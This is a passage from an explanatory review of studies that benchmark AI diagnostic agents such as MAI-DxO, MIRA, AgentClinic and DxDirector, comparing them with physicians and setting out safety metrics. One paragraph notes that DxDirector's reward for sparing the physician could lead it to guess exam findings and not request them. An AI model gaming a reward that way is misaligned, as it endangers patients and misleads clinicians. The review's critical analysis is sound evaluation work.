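GPT-5 alone diagnosed about 240 of the 304 cases correctly, and MAI-DxO diagnosed about 253. Whether the 13 extra cases are more than luck depends on how often the two disagreed. As a hypothetical example, if MAI-DxO solved 20 cases that GPT-5 alone missed and missed seven that GPT-5 alone solved, chance would rarely produce such an uneven split. If the numbers were instead 45 and 32, the difference would still be 13, but it would be much less convincing. In 2025, MAI-DxO's gain with o3 was about ten cases, which Nori and colleagues found was not statistically significant.

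The saving is much larger. The panel reduced GPT-5's average cost by $2,979, or 35%, and the budgeted version reduced it by 73% while still being slightly more accurate than GPT-5 alone. The panel had cut o3's costs by 40% in 2025, so the effect has now appeared with two models. As with o3, part of the saving may come from telling the model to consider cost.

The panel improved accuracy more for weaker models. In 2025, it added an average of 11 percentage points across models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, and the gain was significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini. Nori and colleagues suggest that keeping an explicit list of diagnoses and choosing tests systematically gives weaker models structure they lack. They think the panel mostly makes stronger models' work more disciplined. They also suspect that, without the panel, models follow tendencies from general-purpose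 training that don't suit a diagnostic work-up, and that the panel's instructions override these tendencies.

Among the strongest models, changing the model made surprisingly little difference to accuracy. GPT-5 alone got about one more case right than o3 alone had, and spent $559 more per patient. The comparison is loose because details of the benchmark may have changed between the two versions. The small gain could also mean that the remaining fifth of the cases are very hard to solve from what the simulator provides. If so, SDBench will not be much use for ranking the stronger models released since.

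### Generalists, specialist cases and a chat window

The journal publishes these cases because they are difficult, and a specialist would normally handle many of them. For example, a family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, who arranges the later tests. In SDBench, that doctor must reach the final diagnosis alone and gets no credit for deciding to refer the patient, even though that might be the best decision.

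Nori and colleagues accept this. They chose generalists because the diagnoses cover so much of medicine, and they write that no single doctor should be expected to master them all. They think the models combine a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth, which leaves open whether to compare the models with one doctor or a whole hospital team. EconoTimes points out that the 2026 study still did not include specialist teams.

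Without that comparison, the result applies only to a generalist working alone on a very hard case. This does happen, particularly in the remote and poorly resourced places that Nori and colleagues have in mind, but a large hospital would handle most of these patients differently. "Better than doctors" is therefore too broad a description of the result.

The doctors also worked in an unfamiliar way. They worked by typing and could not see the patient. Each completed an average of 36 cases at 11.8 minutes per case, or about seven hours in total. Work-ups that had taken the original hospital days or weeks took them less time than a normal appointment. They were not rushed, but no patient's health depended on their answers, and they did not learn whether they had been right.

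The ban on outside sources in 2025 was a weaker point in the design, but the researchers had a practical reason for it. The published cases are online, so a doctor might have looked up the answer instead of working it out. Search engines also show AI-written summaries, which could have contained a model's diagnosis. When the researchers allowed references in 2026, they found that the ban had lowered the doctors' scores by perhaps 14 points, which is substantial but less than a quarter of the original gap. If any doctor found a published case online, the 36% is too high.

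Nori et al. list other help that doctors normally have besides references, including colleagues, the care guidelines built into electronic records, and language models.

### Could the models have remembered the answers?

A model trained on these case reports might recognise a patient from the opening lines. The journal keeps the cases behind a paywall, but Nori and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have been trained on them anyway.

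The study's main evidence against memorization comes from 56 recent cases. With o3, MAI-DxO got 47 of them right, or 83.9%. Its overall score of 81.9% implies that it got about 81% of the older cases right. If it had relied heavily on memory, it should have done better on the older cases. Still, with only 56 recent cases, the margin of error is about ten points in either direction, so a modest benefit from memory could go unnoticed.

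The researchers say in one place that the recent cases are "provably outside the training corpora", but elsewhere they say only that most appeared after the models' training data ended. They also ran one case on 26 June 2025, the day the journal published it, so no model could have learned the answer from the article.

The 2026 scores are harder to interpret in this respect. On the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain that the published results combine the hidden cases with the ones used during development, so the 83.2% is not a score on the recent cases alone. Each new generation of models also learns from more recent text, so cases from late 2024 that were new to o3 may not be new to its successors.

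### When the simulator supplies the decisive result

The case from 26 June shows how much can depend on the findings that the simulator, the Gatekeeper, invents. The researchers printed the transcript with each reply marked as real or synthetic. (The agent does not see the marks.)

The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. The opening summary already mentioned thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels and at the back of her abdomen. MAI-DxO asked 15 questions in three rounds before it ordered any tests, and nine of the 15 answers were synthetic. At that point, its leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can scar many organs, followed by Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare condition in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues.

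The panel ordered routine blood tests and a test for IgG4, the antibody that gives IgG4-related disease its name. The IgG4 result, which was synthetic, was normal. The panel then moved IgG4-related disease from first place to third and put Erdheim–Chester disease first. It wrote that a biopsy showing foamy cells positive for the marker CD68 and negative for the marker CD1a would prove the diagnosis, and it ordered the biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones.

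A model with access to the published diagnosis wrote synthetic biopsy and X-ray results. The biopsy result reported foamy cells, positive for CD68 and negative for CD1a. The X-ray result reported the symmetrical hardening of the bone that the panel had described as typical.

The agent's reasoning still had some value. It asked about earlier imaging and received real scan reports that described the abnormal tissue around the kidneys and the aorta, and it had both diseases on its list before it ordered a test. But the evidence that separated the two diseases came from the simulator. In a real patient, the biopsy needle might have missed the abnormal tissue, or the pathologist might have been unsure.

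The researchers argue that the Gatekeeper returns what the test would probably have shown, and that the physicians who reviewed its replies found no leaks. The doctors in the study also used the same simulator, so they too would have received a clear biopsy result if they had ordered one. These points defend the ranking well, but they defend the absolute scores less well, because tests that never mislead should make the cases easier for anyone who thinks of the right disease, though they don't help a doctor who has never heard of it, as might happen with Erdheim–Chester disease.

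The models' shared origins could also affect the scores. In 2025 the Gatekeeper ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, and the judge and the best agent ran on OpenAI's o3. If related models associate similar findings with a disease, an OpenAI agent may interpret the synthetic results more easily than a doctor or another company's model would. Other companies' models also scored well, which suggests that any such advantage doesn't fully explain the agents' scores, but this doesn't show how large the advantage is.

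### The emergency cases

The journal cases included no healthy patients, so in 2025 Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease the patient did not have, or tell whether it would perform as well on everyday illness. The 2026 study therefore added 325 emergency department cases from MIMIC, the Boston hospital database described earlier. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of them correctly, compared with 47% for the doctors.

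These cases partly address the complaint about generalists. They are more typical of what doctors see, and the doctors did better on them, which reduced the agent's lead from 47 points to about 33. The lead is still large, so the rarity of the journal cases cannot fully explain it. DoNews describes the doctors in the study as mainly general practitioners and general internists working alone, and specialists in emergency medicine might have scored higher.

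Memorisation is also less of a concern here, because access to MIMIC records is restricted and a model is less likely to have been trained on them than on a famous journal's case reports.

The emergency scenarios only partly fix the lack of healthy patients. Reuters describes them as coming from emergency room admissions, and the benchmark's website describes the files as similar to discharge summaries. Such a set probably includes few people who go home after a normal examination and some reassurance. The models in Aran's study ordered many unnecessary blood tests for these patients, so the emergency score is weak evidence that MAI-DxO avoids ordering tests that patients don't need.

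The new cases don't solve the problem of synthetic findings and may make it worse, because a discharge summary is usually much shorter than a journal's case discussion and would leave more gaps for the Gatekeeper to fill. The costs are also still estimates from a price list, and EconoTimes notes that no hospital has observed the savings.

The chat format probably explains part of why the doctors matched the reference diagnosis only 47% of the time. The reference diagnosis in a hospital record is normally the one reached by the patient's own doctors, who could see the patient, ask colleagues and often observe for several days. The 47% is therefore not an estimate of how often emergency doctors are right or wrong in practice.

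The agent did no better on the more typical cases than on the puzzles, which is also odd, because the doctors scored 11 points higher on the typical cases. Thin records could be one reason. Another could be that a journal case usually ends with a well-established diagnosis, whereas a discharge diagnosis is sometimes only the ward's best explanation. If the recorded diagnosis was mistaken, an agent that disagreed with it would be marked wrong.

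Both sets of cases come largely from two teaching hospitals in Boston. Microsoft plans to run a study with real patients at one of them, Beth Israel Deaconess, which is also the source of the MIMIC records.

### Running the benchmark again

In 2025 only Microsoft could run SDBench. It has since released the code, and Nori and colleagues explain on the benchmark's website how to test other models and agents. Researchers can apply for access to the emergency cases, but they need a licence from the journal for the other set. The software comes with five made-up cases for trying it out, and Nori and colleagues warn against using these to report diagnostic performance.

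Because the code is available, outsiders can test several of the objections. They could tell plain GPT-5 to keep costs down and see how much of the panel's saving remains. Replacing the Gatekeeper and the judge with models from a different company would show whether OpenAI's agents had an advantage. Journal cases published after the model's training data ended would address memorisation. It would also help to label every synthetic reply, as the researchers did for the woman with breathlessness, and to report accuracy separately for cases in which the decisive result was real.

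## How do agents perform on hospital records and in simulated clinics?

Microsoft's emergency cases came from MIMIC, a collection of Boston hospital records that other groups have used to build simulated hospitals. Some agents in these hospitals also prescribe drugs, request operations and decide whom to admit, so researchers can evaluate more than their diagnoses.

### MIRA and its virtual hospital

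*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), an agent that works in a virtual hospital record system isolated from real ones. MIRA starts with a simulated patient's main symptom and questions the patient. It has 11 tools for examining, testing, treating and admitting the patient, which together offer more than 85,000 options. The software accepts only valid options, so MIRA can't order a test that doesn't exist, as Hager and colleagues' models sometimes tried to. GPT-4o runs the conversation and o1-preview writes plans for it, though both models were old by the time the study appeared in June 2026.

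The 574 emergency patients each had one of eight conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis, pancreatitis, pneumonia, a urinary infection, a clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism) or pancreatic cancer. MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's for 88.9% of them. It missed two of the 148 patients with appendicitis, but was right for only 72% of those with pneumonia and 78% of those with urinary infections.

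For 311 of the cases, two groups of physicians in Germany used the same tools through an interface that resembled hospital software. One group had four board-certified physicians. The other had four residents, one radiologist and one specialist in blood diseases and cancer, a mix that Ferber and colleagues consider typical of German emergency departments.

| | MIRA | Board-certified group | Mixed group |
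|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Physical examination requested | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Share of the blood tests on file that they ordered | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |

MIRA got about 30 more of the 311 cases right than the board-certified group did. That is good evidence that MIRA does better than doctors in this simulator, but the doctors' 78% is a poor estimate of how often they are right about real patients. Ferber and colleagues included a patient only if the emergency department's working diagnosis corresponded to the final one, so the doctors who originally saw these patients had been broadly right every time. They applied this filter because the simulator holds only the first 24 hours of results. But it also removed patients whose illness first looked like something else, whom an agent that anchors on its first diagnosis would be most likely to harm.

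The ordering screen may partly explain why MIRA ordered more blood tests than the physicians. To make the task harder for the agent, Ferber and colleagues left out ready-made panels. Physicians who would normally order a set of liver tests with one click had to tick each test on a long list, whereas a model can write out 20 names as easily as two. The physicians ordered slightly more imaging than MIRA, so MIRA's extra tests were mostly inexpensive blood tests.

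Ferber and colleagues conclude that MIRA ordered fewer tests than the hospital had. The 51.1% figure alone doesn't show this, because it leaves out tests that MIRA ordered and the hospital did not. The researchers also used a measure that penalises an extra test twice as heavily as a missed one, and by that measure MIRA's orders were still closer to the record than the physicians' were.

### MIRA's treatment plans and admissions

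Among patients whom both MIRA and the physicians had diagnosed correctly, MIRA's prescriptions followed guidelines more often than the physicians' did, by an average of 35 percentage points. A later study gives reason to doubt that this surprisingly large gap would appear on a ward. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the same automated evaluator to the drugs that the Boston hospital had ordered on the first day. The hospital's orders followed the guidelines 81% of the time, compared with 59% to 80% for three versions of MIRA with newer models. The physicians in Ferber and colleagues' study may have left out routine items such as fluids and painkillers because no patient depended on their drug charts.

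One board-certified physician also checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients, including drugs they already took at home. Fifteen had the wrong route (by mouth or into a vein, for example), and 11 had the wrong dose. The physician found no severe drug interactions, allergy conflicts or doses unsafe for the patient's kidneys. But with only 56 patients checked, any one of these three problems could still affect about 5% of patients.

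Every patient in the main test had needed hospital admission. To find out whether MIRA would send anyone home, Ferber and colleagues wrote 80 more cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, all variations on 20 real patients. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission and nine of the 42 who didn't. Admitting someone unnecessarily is usually safer than sending home someone who needs admission, although it takes up beds and exposes people to hospital infections.

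The team also changed the simulated patients in six ways, for example by making them very anxious or able to speak only French. Changing the patient's sex had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by 10 points. Ferber and colleagues call MIRA's performance stable because this drop was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing six changes. But they tried each change on only 80 patients, so a real drop of several points would be easy to miss.

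### Newer models in the same hospital

In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) adapted MIRA to run on a hospital's own computers, so patient records never have to leave the building. They excluded pancreatic cancer, which left 551 cases. Their best downloadable model, Qwen-3.5, diagnosed 90.0% correctly, and GPT-5.2, running on outside servers, diagnosed 90.7%. Adding a second agent to criticise the differential diagnosis lowered another model's accuracy from 88.4% to 87.1%. The second agent's role is similar to Dr. Challenger's in Microsoft's panel, so this result is a further reason to doubt that debate helps by itself.

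GPT-5.2 is much stronger than GPT-4o, yet it scored only about two points higher than the original MIRA did on a similar set of patients. There may be little room left for improvement. Physicians reviewed 181 of the cases and judged that in 4.4% of them the agent's diagnosis was valid but differed from the record. One patient's scan showed epiploic appendagitis, an inflamed tag of fat on the outside of the bowel. The hospital's billing system had no code for this condition and the staff had filed it under diverticulitis, so the agent's diagnosis was marked wrong even though it matched the radiologist's.

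Bao and colleagues compared this newer version, MIRA-v2, with their own agent, Decision2Care, on 546 admissions covering 12 diseases. Decision2Care does not write out its reasoning. At each step, a specialised model assigns a probability to every available option, and ordinary code carries out the most likely action. The code orders a laboratory test if the model puts the probability that the patient needs it at 50% or more. A reviewer can inspect the probability of each option, but the code doesn't weigh a test's value against its cost, as the theory of testing would require.

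| Agent | Correct | Median time | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 seconds | $0.002 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 93 seconds | $0.04 |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92 seconds | $0.13 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100 seconds | $0.15 |

All four cost very little compared with a single blood test. The speed is more useful, because it let Bao and colleagues remove one type of result from every file and repeat the diagnosis. Removing pancreatic enzyme results lowered accuracy by 54 points among the pancreatitis patients who had that test, while removing routine blood tests changed overall accuracy by no more than 1.3 points. If the same is true of MIRA, most of its extra blood tests contributed little to the diagnosis, although some would have helped with treatment. For example, Decision2Care was much less likely to replace a patient's electrolytes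 when it had no electrolyte, kidney or glucose results.

### Which diagnoses to pass to a doctor

Zhang and colleagues had the agent diagnose each patient five times. In 272 of the 551 cases, its five answers agreed almost completely, and 269 of those diagnoses were right. A hospital could send the other 279 cases to a doctor, who would see 49 of the agent's 52 errors. Decision2Care did about as well using a single confidence score to decide which cases to refer. It kept 269 of 546 cases and got four of them wrong.

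In all four cases, a single imaging report had made the agent confident. One patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent accepted that diagnosis without ever ordering a pancreatic enzyme test. When the researchers later added the enzyme result, the agent kept its diagnosis, but its confidence fell far enough to send the case to a doctor.

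Sorting cases this way works less well when the cases are harder. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, had a small version of Qwen rate whether the evidence alone was sufficient, without seeing its own diagnosis or reasoning. In the half of MIRA's cases with the highest ratings, 98.9% of the diagnoses were right. But on VivaBench, the oral-exam cases drawn from published reports, they could not reliably keep accuracy above their 95% target, so their procedure sent every patient to a doctor.

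### AgentClinic

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier kind of simulated clinic, tested on models that were already old when the paper was published. Language models play every role. The model under test is the doctor, while others play the patient, report test results, and compare the doctor's diagnosis with the reference. The doctor has 20 interactions with the patient and the test reporter before it must give a diagnosis.

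| Doctor | Cases based on exam questions | Cases based on hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 42.9% |
| Three physicians | 54% | – |
| GPT-4 | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.0% | 8.5% |

The physicians' figure has a spread of 28.5 points either way, so we can't tell from it whether Claude 3.5 did better or worse than a typical doctor.

The exam cases came from MedQA, a set of questions modeled on the American medical licensing exam. For some models, accuracy in the stepwise version fell to less than a tenth of its level on the original questions, and a model's exam score only weakly predicted its performance in the simulated clinic. A review from Stanford Medicine (2026) describes similar declines in other studies where models had to ask follow-up questions or revise their decisions. It also describes an experiment that replaced the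 right option in exam questions with "none of the other answers". Accuracy fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third, so part of a good exam score probably comes from having the list of options.

Small changes to the simulated clinic had large effects. GPT-4's accuracy was 52% with 20 interactions, but fell to 25% with 10 and dropped slightly with 30. GPT-4 also scored 6 points lower when a weaker model played the patient, perhaps because that patient gave less detailed answers.

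Schmidgall and colleagues also instructed the doctor or the patient to act out a bias. A biased doctor might fixate on a recent case, and a biased patient might distrust the doctor and hold back information. GPT-4's accuracy fell by at most 4 points. Mixtral, a weaker model, fell from 37% to 29% when its doctor had a cognitive bias such as anchoring. But GPT-4 sometimes refused to play the part, and in the gender-bias test it openly rejected the instruction in 25 of 215 conversations, so its small losses are not strong evidence of good judgement.

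In another experiment, the doctor agent could edit a notebook and carry it from one patient to the next, much like the notes in Ren and colleagues' DxEvolve. The notebook raised Llama 3's accuracy by up to 92% in relative terms, to about 41%, but GPT-3.5 did worse with every tool tested. A notebook helps only if the model records useful lessons, and a wrong lesson from one patient could mislead it about many others.

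### Do general-purpose agents do better?

Manus is a commercial agent that plans a task, carries it out with tools such as a web browser, and checks its own work. OpenManus is a free counterpart. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenManus, built on Meta's Llama 4, with Llama 4 alone. Manus is a closed product, so the researchers couldn't connect it to AgentClinic.

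| AgentClinic exam cases | Correct | Tokens per case | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 alone | 51.4% | 14,576 | 32 seconds |
| OpenManus | 48.1% | 92,954 | 39 seconds |
| OpenManus with medical instructions | 56.5% | 142,316 | 55 seconds |
| The same, with encouragement to use its tools | 60.3% | 168,957 | 69 seconds |

A token is a word or part of a word, and developers usually charge by the token. The last version used almost 12 times as many tokens as Llama 4 and gained 9 points, which was not statistically significant. On the hospital cases, the best version scored 28% and Llama 4 scored 21%, which was also not a significant difference. When cases included medical images that the doctor had to request, a version with a special image tool did no better than Llama 4.

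Llama 4 alone could already question the patient and order tests, so this experiment measured what extra planning and web browsing add to a model that already works step by step. It didn't compare working step by step with giving a single answer. The extra planning and browsing seem to add little, which makes sense for cases like these, where the missing facts are about the patient and aren't on any website.

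OpenManus scored 30.3% on 862 hard multiple-choice questions with no patient to interview, significantly better than Llama 4's 23.2%, but it used about 100 times as many tokens. Manus scored only 16.1%. The agents' own safeguards filtered out 89.9% of hallucinations (statements the model had made up), but Liu and colleagues still describe hallucinations as prevalent.

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 diagnosed 1.4% of the exam cases correctly, although the older GPT-4 had managed 51.6% in Schmidgall and colleagues' tests. On the image cases, for which Liu and colleagues report the details, GPT-4.1 reached the limit without giving any diagnosis more than 93% of the time, so its low score does not mean it knew less medicine. An agent that gives no diagnosis is no use to a patient, but a clearer instruction about when to stop might have fixed much of the problem.

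### Calling on a physician only when necessary

In most of these simulations, the agent orders a test and software supplies the result. DxDirector-7B instead works with a physician and is designed to limit demands on the physician's time. *DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the model to start from a vague complaint and break the case into a series of questions. The model labels each question by who should answer it. It answers questions of medical knowledge or inference itself and asks a physician for anything that requires hands or equipment, such as an examination or a scan.

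Xu and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an old and small model, on medical texts and then on 10,178 worked examples. In the last stage of training, the model tried several possible next questions at each step. It received a higher reward for questions that led to a correct answer, and among those, the reward was higher for questions that left the physician with less work.

DxDirector was tested on 26,018 cases, including 22,901 rare-disease cases from published reports. GPT-4o played the physician and looked up each requested finding in the full case. DxDirector was more accurate than much larger models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, and needed less help from the simulated physician. However, DxDirector was trained to work in this unusual way, while the larger models were only prompted to do so. The result is good evidence for the training method, but it doesn't show that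 a small model has more medical knowledge than a large one.

Rewarding the model for not involving the physician could also cause harm. If a model can guess that a patient's abdomen is soft and still name the right disease, it gets a higher reward for guessing than for asking someone to check. The researchers include a separate program that monitors for high-risk situations and lets a physician take over, which should help if it detects the risk in time.

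Xu and colleagues also tested DxDirector on 160 real cases from a leading Chinese hospital. In many departments, specialists judged that its diagnosis could replace their own in 60% to 75% of cases. The cases came from nine departments, an average of about 18 patients each, so the difference between 60% and 75% in one department is about three patients.

### A patient who gets worse

In the simulations above, the patient's condition stays fixed and test results arrive at once. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, used BodyInteract, a commercial training program in which tests take time and the patient's condition can change. Their agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked from the same screen as a human user and had to interpret images and sounds as well as text.

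The four cases were pneumonia, a stroke, heart failure and low blood sugar at home. The researchers compared the agent with more than 14,000 attempts by medical students and with one emergency physician. The agent stabilised the patients at least as often as the students did and matched or beat them on speed and diagnostic accuracy. Most of its actions resembled the physician's. It ordered the most informative tests early, and its stated confidence was close to how often it was right, whereas other researchers have found poor probability estimates.

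The many student attempts show precisely how students handle the study's four patients, but four patients are too few to show how the agent would handle others or to judge its confidence, because repeating a case doesn't add a new disease. The students were also still learning, and one physician can't represent the range of good practice.

The agent talked to patients less than the students or the physician did. This had little effect on its performance here, because a user could complete the cases without most of the recommended conversation, but it could matter more in a case like the invented thyroid case.

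### Why the scores cannot be ranked together

GPT-4o diagnosed 24.0% of the hospital cases in AgentClinic and 88.9% of those in MIRA. Both sets of cases came from MIMIC-IV. MIRA also had o1-preview to help it plan, but planning is unlikely to account for a difference of 65 points. The two tests differ in several other ways:

| | AgentClinic's hospital cases | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | A random sample | Eight diseases, with physicians removing cases that lacked essential information |
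| Requests | 20 interactions in all | 20 turns, with several requests allowed in each |
| Test results | A language model reports them from a summary that GPT-4 drafted | Software returns data from the hospital record |
| History | Patient's part of the summary | A doctor's full written history |

The choice of diseases probably affects accuracy a great deal. Of MIRA's 574 patients, 148 had appendicitis, so a program that always answered "appendicitis" would be right 26% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o was on AgentClinic's hospital cases.

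The score also depends on what the agent can learn at the start. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the written history from the simulated patient, which then had to make up its answers, accuracy fell from 91% to 70%. Bao and colleagues left out admissions whose history revealed the diagnosis, and their set contains 437 of the 551 MIRA-v2 cases. On the remaining pneumonia patients, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 53% of the time, whereas GPT-4o had been right for 72% in the original MIRA study. This difference is not good evidence that GPT-4o is better at recognising pneumonia, because Bao and colleagues had only 21 such patients and the two studies did not use the same group.

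The gap in performance between two models also depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen-3.5 on three sets of cases, and Qiu, Sun and colleagues ran a much smaller Qwen model on cases from the same three sources.

| Cases | Qwen-3.5 | Small Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA-v2, seven diseases | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Hager and colleagues' abdominal cases, four diseases | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| VivaBench, ten specialty groups | 72.2% | 48.2% |

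The small model looks almost as good on the abdominal cases and far worse on VivaBench. The comparison is loose because the second team used only some of the abdominal and VivaBench cases. A hospital that chose its model by the middle row might save money on hardware but get worse diagnoses when patients were less predictable.

Qwen-3.5 did worse with four possible diseases than with seven, so having fewer options didn't guarantee a higher score. The abdominal diseases are easy to confuse with one another, and the two tests also mark answers differently. On VivaBench, Zhang and colleagues accepted a close match to the reference diagnosis. Counting only exact matches would have produced a much lower score, as Chiu and colleagues' results showed.

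### What the loop and newer models add

Whether diagnosing step by step works better than giving a single answer depends on what information the single answer is based on. Decision2Care named the correct diagnosis for 59% of patients from the history alone and for 86.5% after its work-up. Bao and colleagues tracked its differential and found that new results moved the correct disease into first place for about 124 of the 546 patients and out of it for four. The comparison between the history alone and the work-up is the relevant one for a doctor meeting a new patient, and it strongly favours gathering evidence.

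As the earlier comparisons showed, a model that receives the whole file at once usually does even better, but in an emergency department nobody has the complete file yet.

The older scores probably understate how well current agents perform, especially on difficult cases. AgentClinic's best result came from Claude 3.5, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models have less room to improve on MIRA's patients, because the best agents already agree with the record about nine times out of ten and some of the remaining disagreements are due to errors in the record.

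Pneumonia is an exception. Every model that Zhang and colleagues tried was less accurate on pneumonia than on the other six diseases, and the physicians in Ferber and colleagues' study struggled with it too. Some of those patients' files may have contained too little information for anyone to be sure of the diagnosis. If so, examining the patient again would help more than using a better model.

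## What would show that such an agent is safe to use with patients?

The best agents' diagnoses match the hospital record for about nine in ten of MIRA's patients, but an average like that is a poor measure of safety. Suppose 1,000 people visit a clinic and 2% have a serious disease. An agent flags 90% of those who have the disease and 10% of those who don't.

| | Has the disease | Doesn't have it |
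|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 |

The agent classifies 900 of the 1,000 people correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. But only 18 of the 116 people it flags (16%) have the disease, and it misses two others who do. A program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate, even though it would miss all 20 people with the disease.

The share of flags that are right depends on how many of the people tested have the disease. If half of the 1,000 people had it, the same agent would flag 450 people correctly and 50 wrongly, and 90% of its flags would be right. Evaluators who test only sick patients, as Nori and colleagues did with the journal cases, can't find out how many healthy people an agent would wrongly flag.

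### Counting the dangerous misses

The most direct safety measure is the miss rate for dangerous conditions:

miss rate = patients whose dangerous condition the agent missed / all patients who had one

Doctors need to list the conditions and define a miss before the test starts. A miss could mean that the agent's final diagnosis was wrong, or that the agent would have sent the patient home without the care the condition required. The second definition is closer to what matters, because an agent that mistakes one emergency for another may still get the patient to hospital in time.

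Evaluators need many patients to show that an agent rarely misses a condition. If the agent misses none of *n* patients with the condition, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 patients with the condition and no misses. At a clinic where 2% of visitors have it, evaluators would have to test the agent on about 15,000 people to find that many. They can save time by taking the 300 cases from old records, but they then have to measure false alarms separately, on ordinary visits.

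### Weighing errors by harm

A missed heart attack and an unnecessary blood test both count as one error, so evaluators can give each type of error a weight that reflects how much harm it does:

average harm = (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / N

Here n₁ is the number of errors of the first type, w₁ is the weight of each, and N is the number of patients. Pauker and Kassirer's theory suggests weighting a missed case by the treatment benefit the patient loses, and a false alarm by the harm from whatever follows it.

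Suppose the clinic could replace its agent with a more cautious one that flags 95% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. The table gives the total harm per 1,000 patients when a false alarm has a weight of 1.

| Agent | Missed | False alarms | Harm if a miss counts 50 | Harm if a miss counts 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 98 | 198 | 498 |
| More cautious | 1 | 196 | 246 | 396 |
| Never flags anyone | 20 | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

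The original agent is better if a miss is less than 98 times as bad as a false alarm, and the cautious agent is better if a miss is worse than that. The cautious agent is less accurate, at 80%, so a hospital that chose by accuracy would reject it even if the disease were usually fatal. Because the weights given to misses and false alarms can change which agent scores better, evaluators should set them before seeing any results.

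Evaluations should count harmful and needless procedures as a separate measure. Reviewers can mark the low-yield orders in each trajectory and report the number per 100 patients, with separate figures for blood tests, scans and invasive procedures. If all 116 flagged people had a biopsy with a 1% risk of serious complications, about one would have a serious complication, and there would be an 84% chance that this person did not have the disease.

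### Confidence that matches the facts

If a hospital lets an agent's confidence decide which patients a doctor sees, the confidence has to be calibrated. To check, evaluators sort the diagnoses into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The usual summary is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × | average confidence in group k − share correct in group k |

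Diagnoses need to be grouped by confidence because overconfidence in some can cancel out underconfidence in others when they are averaged together. Suppose an agent makes 100 diagnoses with 95% confidence and gets 85 right, then makes 100 with 60% confidence and gets 70 right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 77.5%, but each group is off by 10 percentage points, so the calibration error is 10 points. A hospital would be most tempted to leave the 95% group unchecked, and that group contains 15 errors, when the agent's confidence implies five.

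### Running the same case again

Language models can act differently on two runs of the same case, but most evaluations run each case only once. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of how clinical agents act over repeated runs, concludes that one run can show whether an agent was right but not whether it is consistent.

A stable average score doesn't show that an agent is reliable for each patient, because its answers can change from run to run while the errors balance out. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about patient records, such as predicting a patient's diagnoses. The overall score had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. Yet the model gave the same set of answers in all five runs for only 30% to 75% of the questions, depending on the type of question and on whether it searched for the evidence itself. Some of the changes may have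 been minor, since an answer could list several diagnoses.

Part of the variation can come from wording. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), researchers ran a case 500 times, counted the distinct diagnoses, and calculated the entropy of the answers. To separate differences in wording from differences in substance, they then mapped each answer to a clinical category and calculated the entropy again. If a model answered "heart attack" in half of the runs and "myocardial infarction" in the other half, the first entropy would be 1 bit and the second would be zero, because the terms mean the same thing. If it answered "heart attack" in half and "acid reflux" in the other half, both entropies would be 1 bit. The categories must be narrow enough for this method to work, because one as broad as "heart disease" would hide a change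 from a heart attack to a harmless murmur.

The judge model also adds variation. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of agents in online consultations, researchers had the judge score the same recorded consultations three times. The overall verdict stayed the same in 90.2% to 94.0% of them. An evaluator who doesn't measure this variation will attribute some of the judge's inconsistency to the agent.

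Consistency also has to be judged together with accuracy. Suppose two agents are each right 90% of the time. The first always fails on the same 10% of patients, while the second has an independent 10% chance of failing on any patient in each run. Five runs of the first agent would always agree, so a majority vote would not correct its errors. Five runs of the second would all be right for only 59% of patients, but a majority vote would be right for 99%, which makes the less consistent agent easier to make safe. Real agents are probably somewhere in between, since Zhang and colleagues found that near-complete agreement over five runs was a very good sign, but not a guarantee, that the answer was right.

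### Conduct beyond the diagnosis

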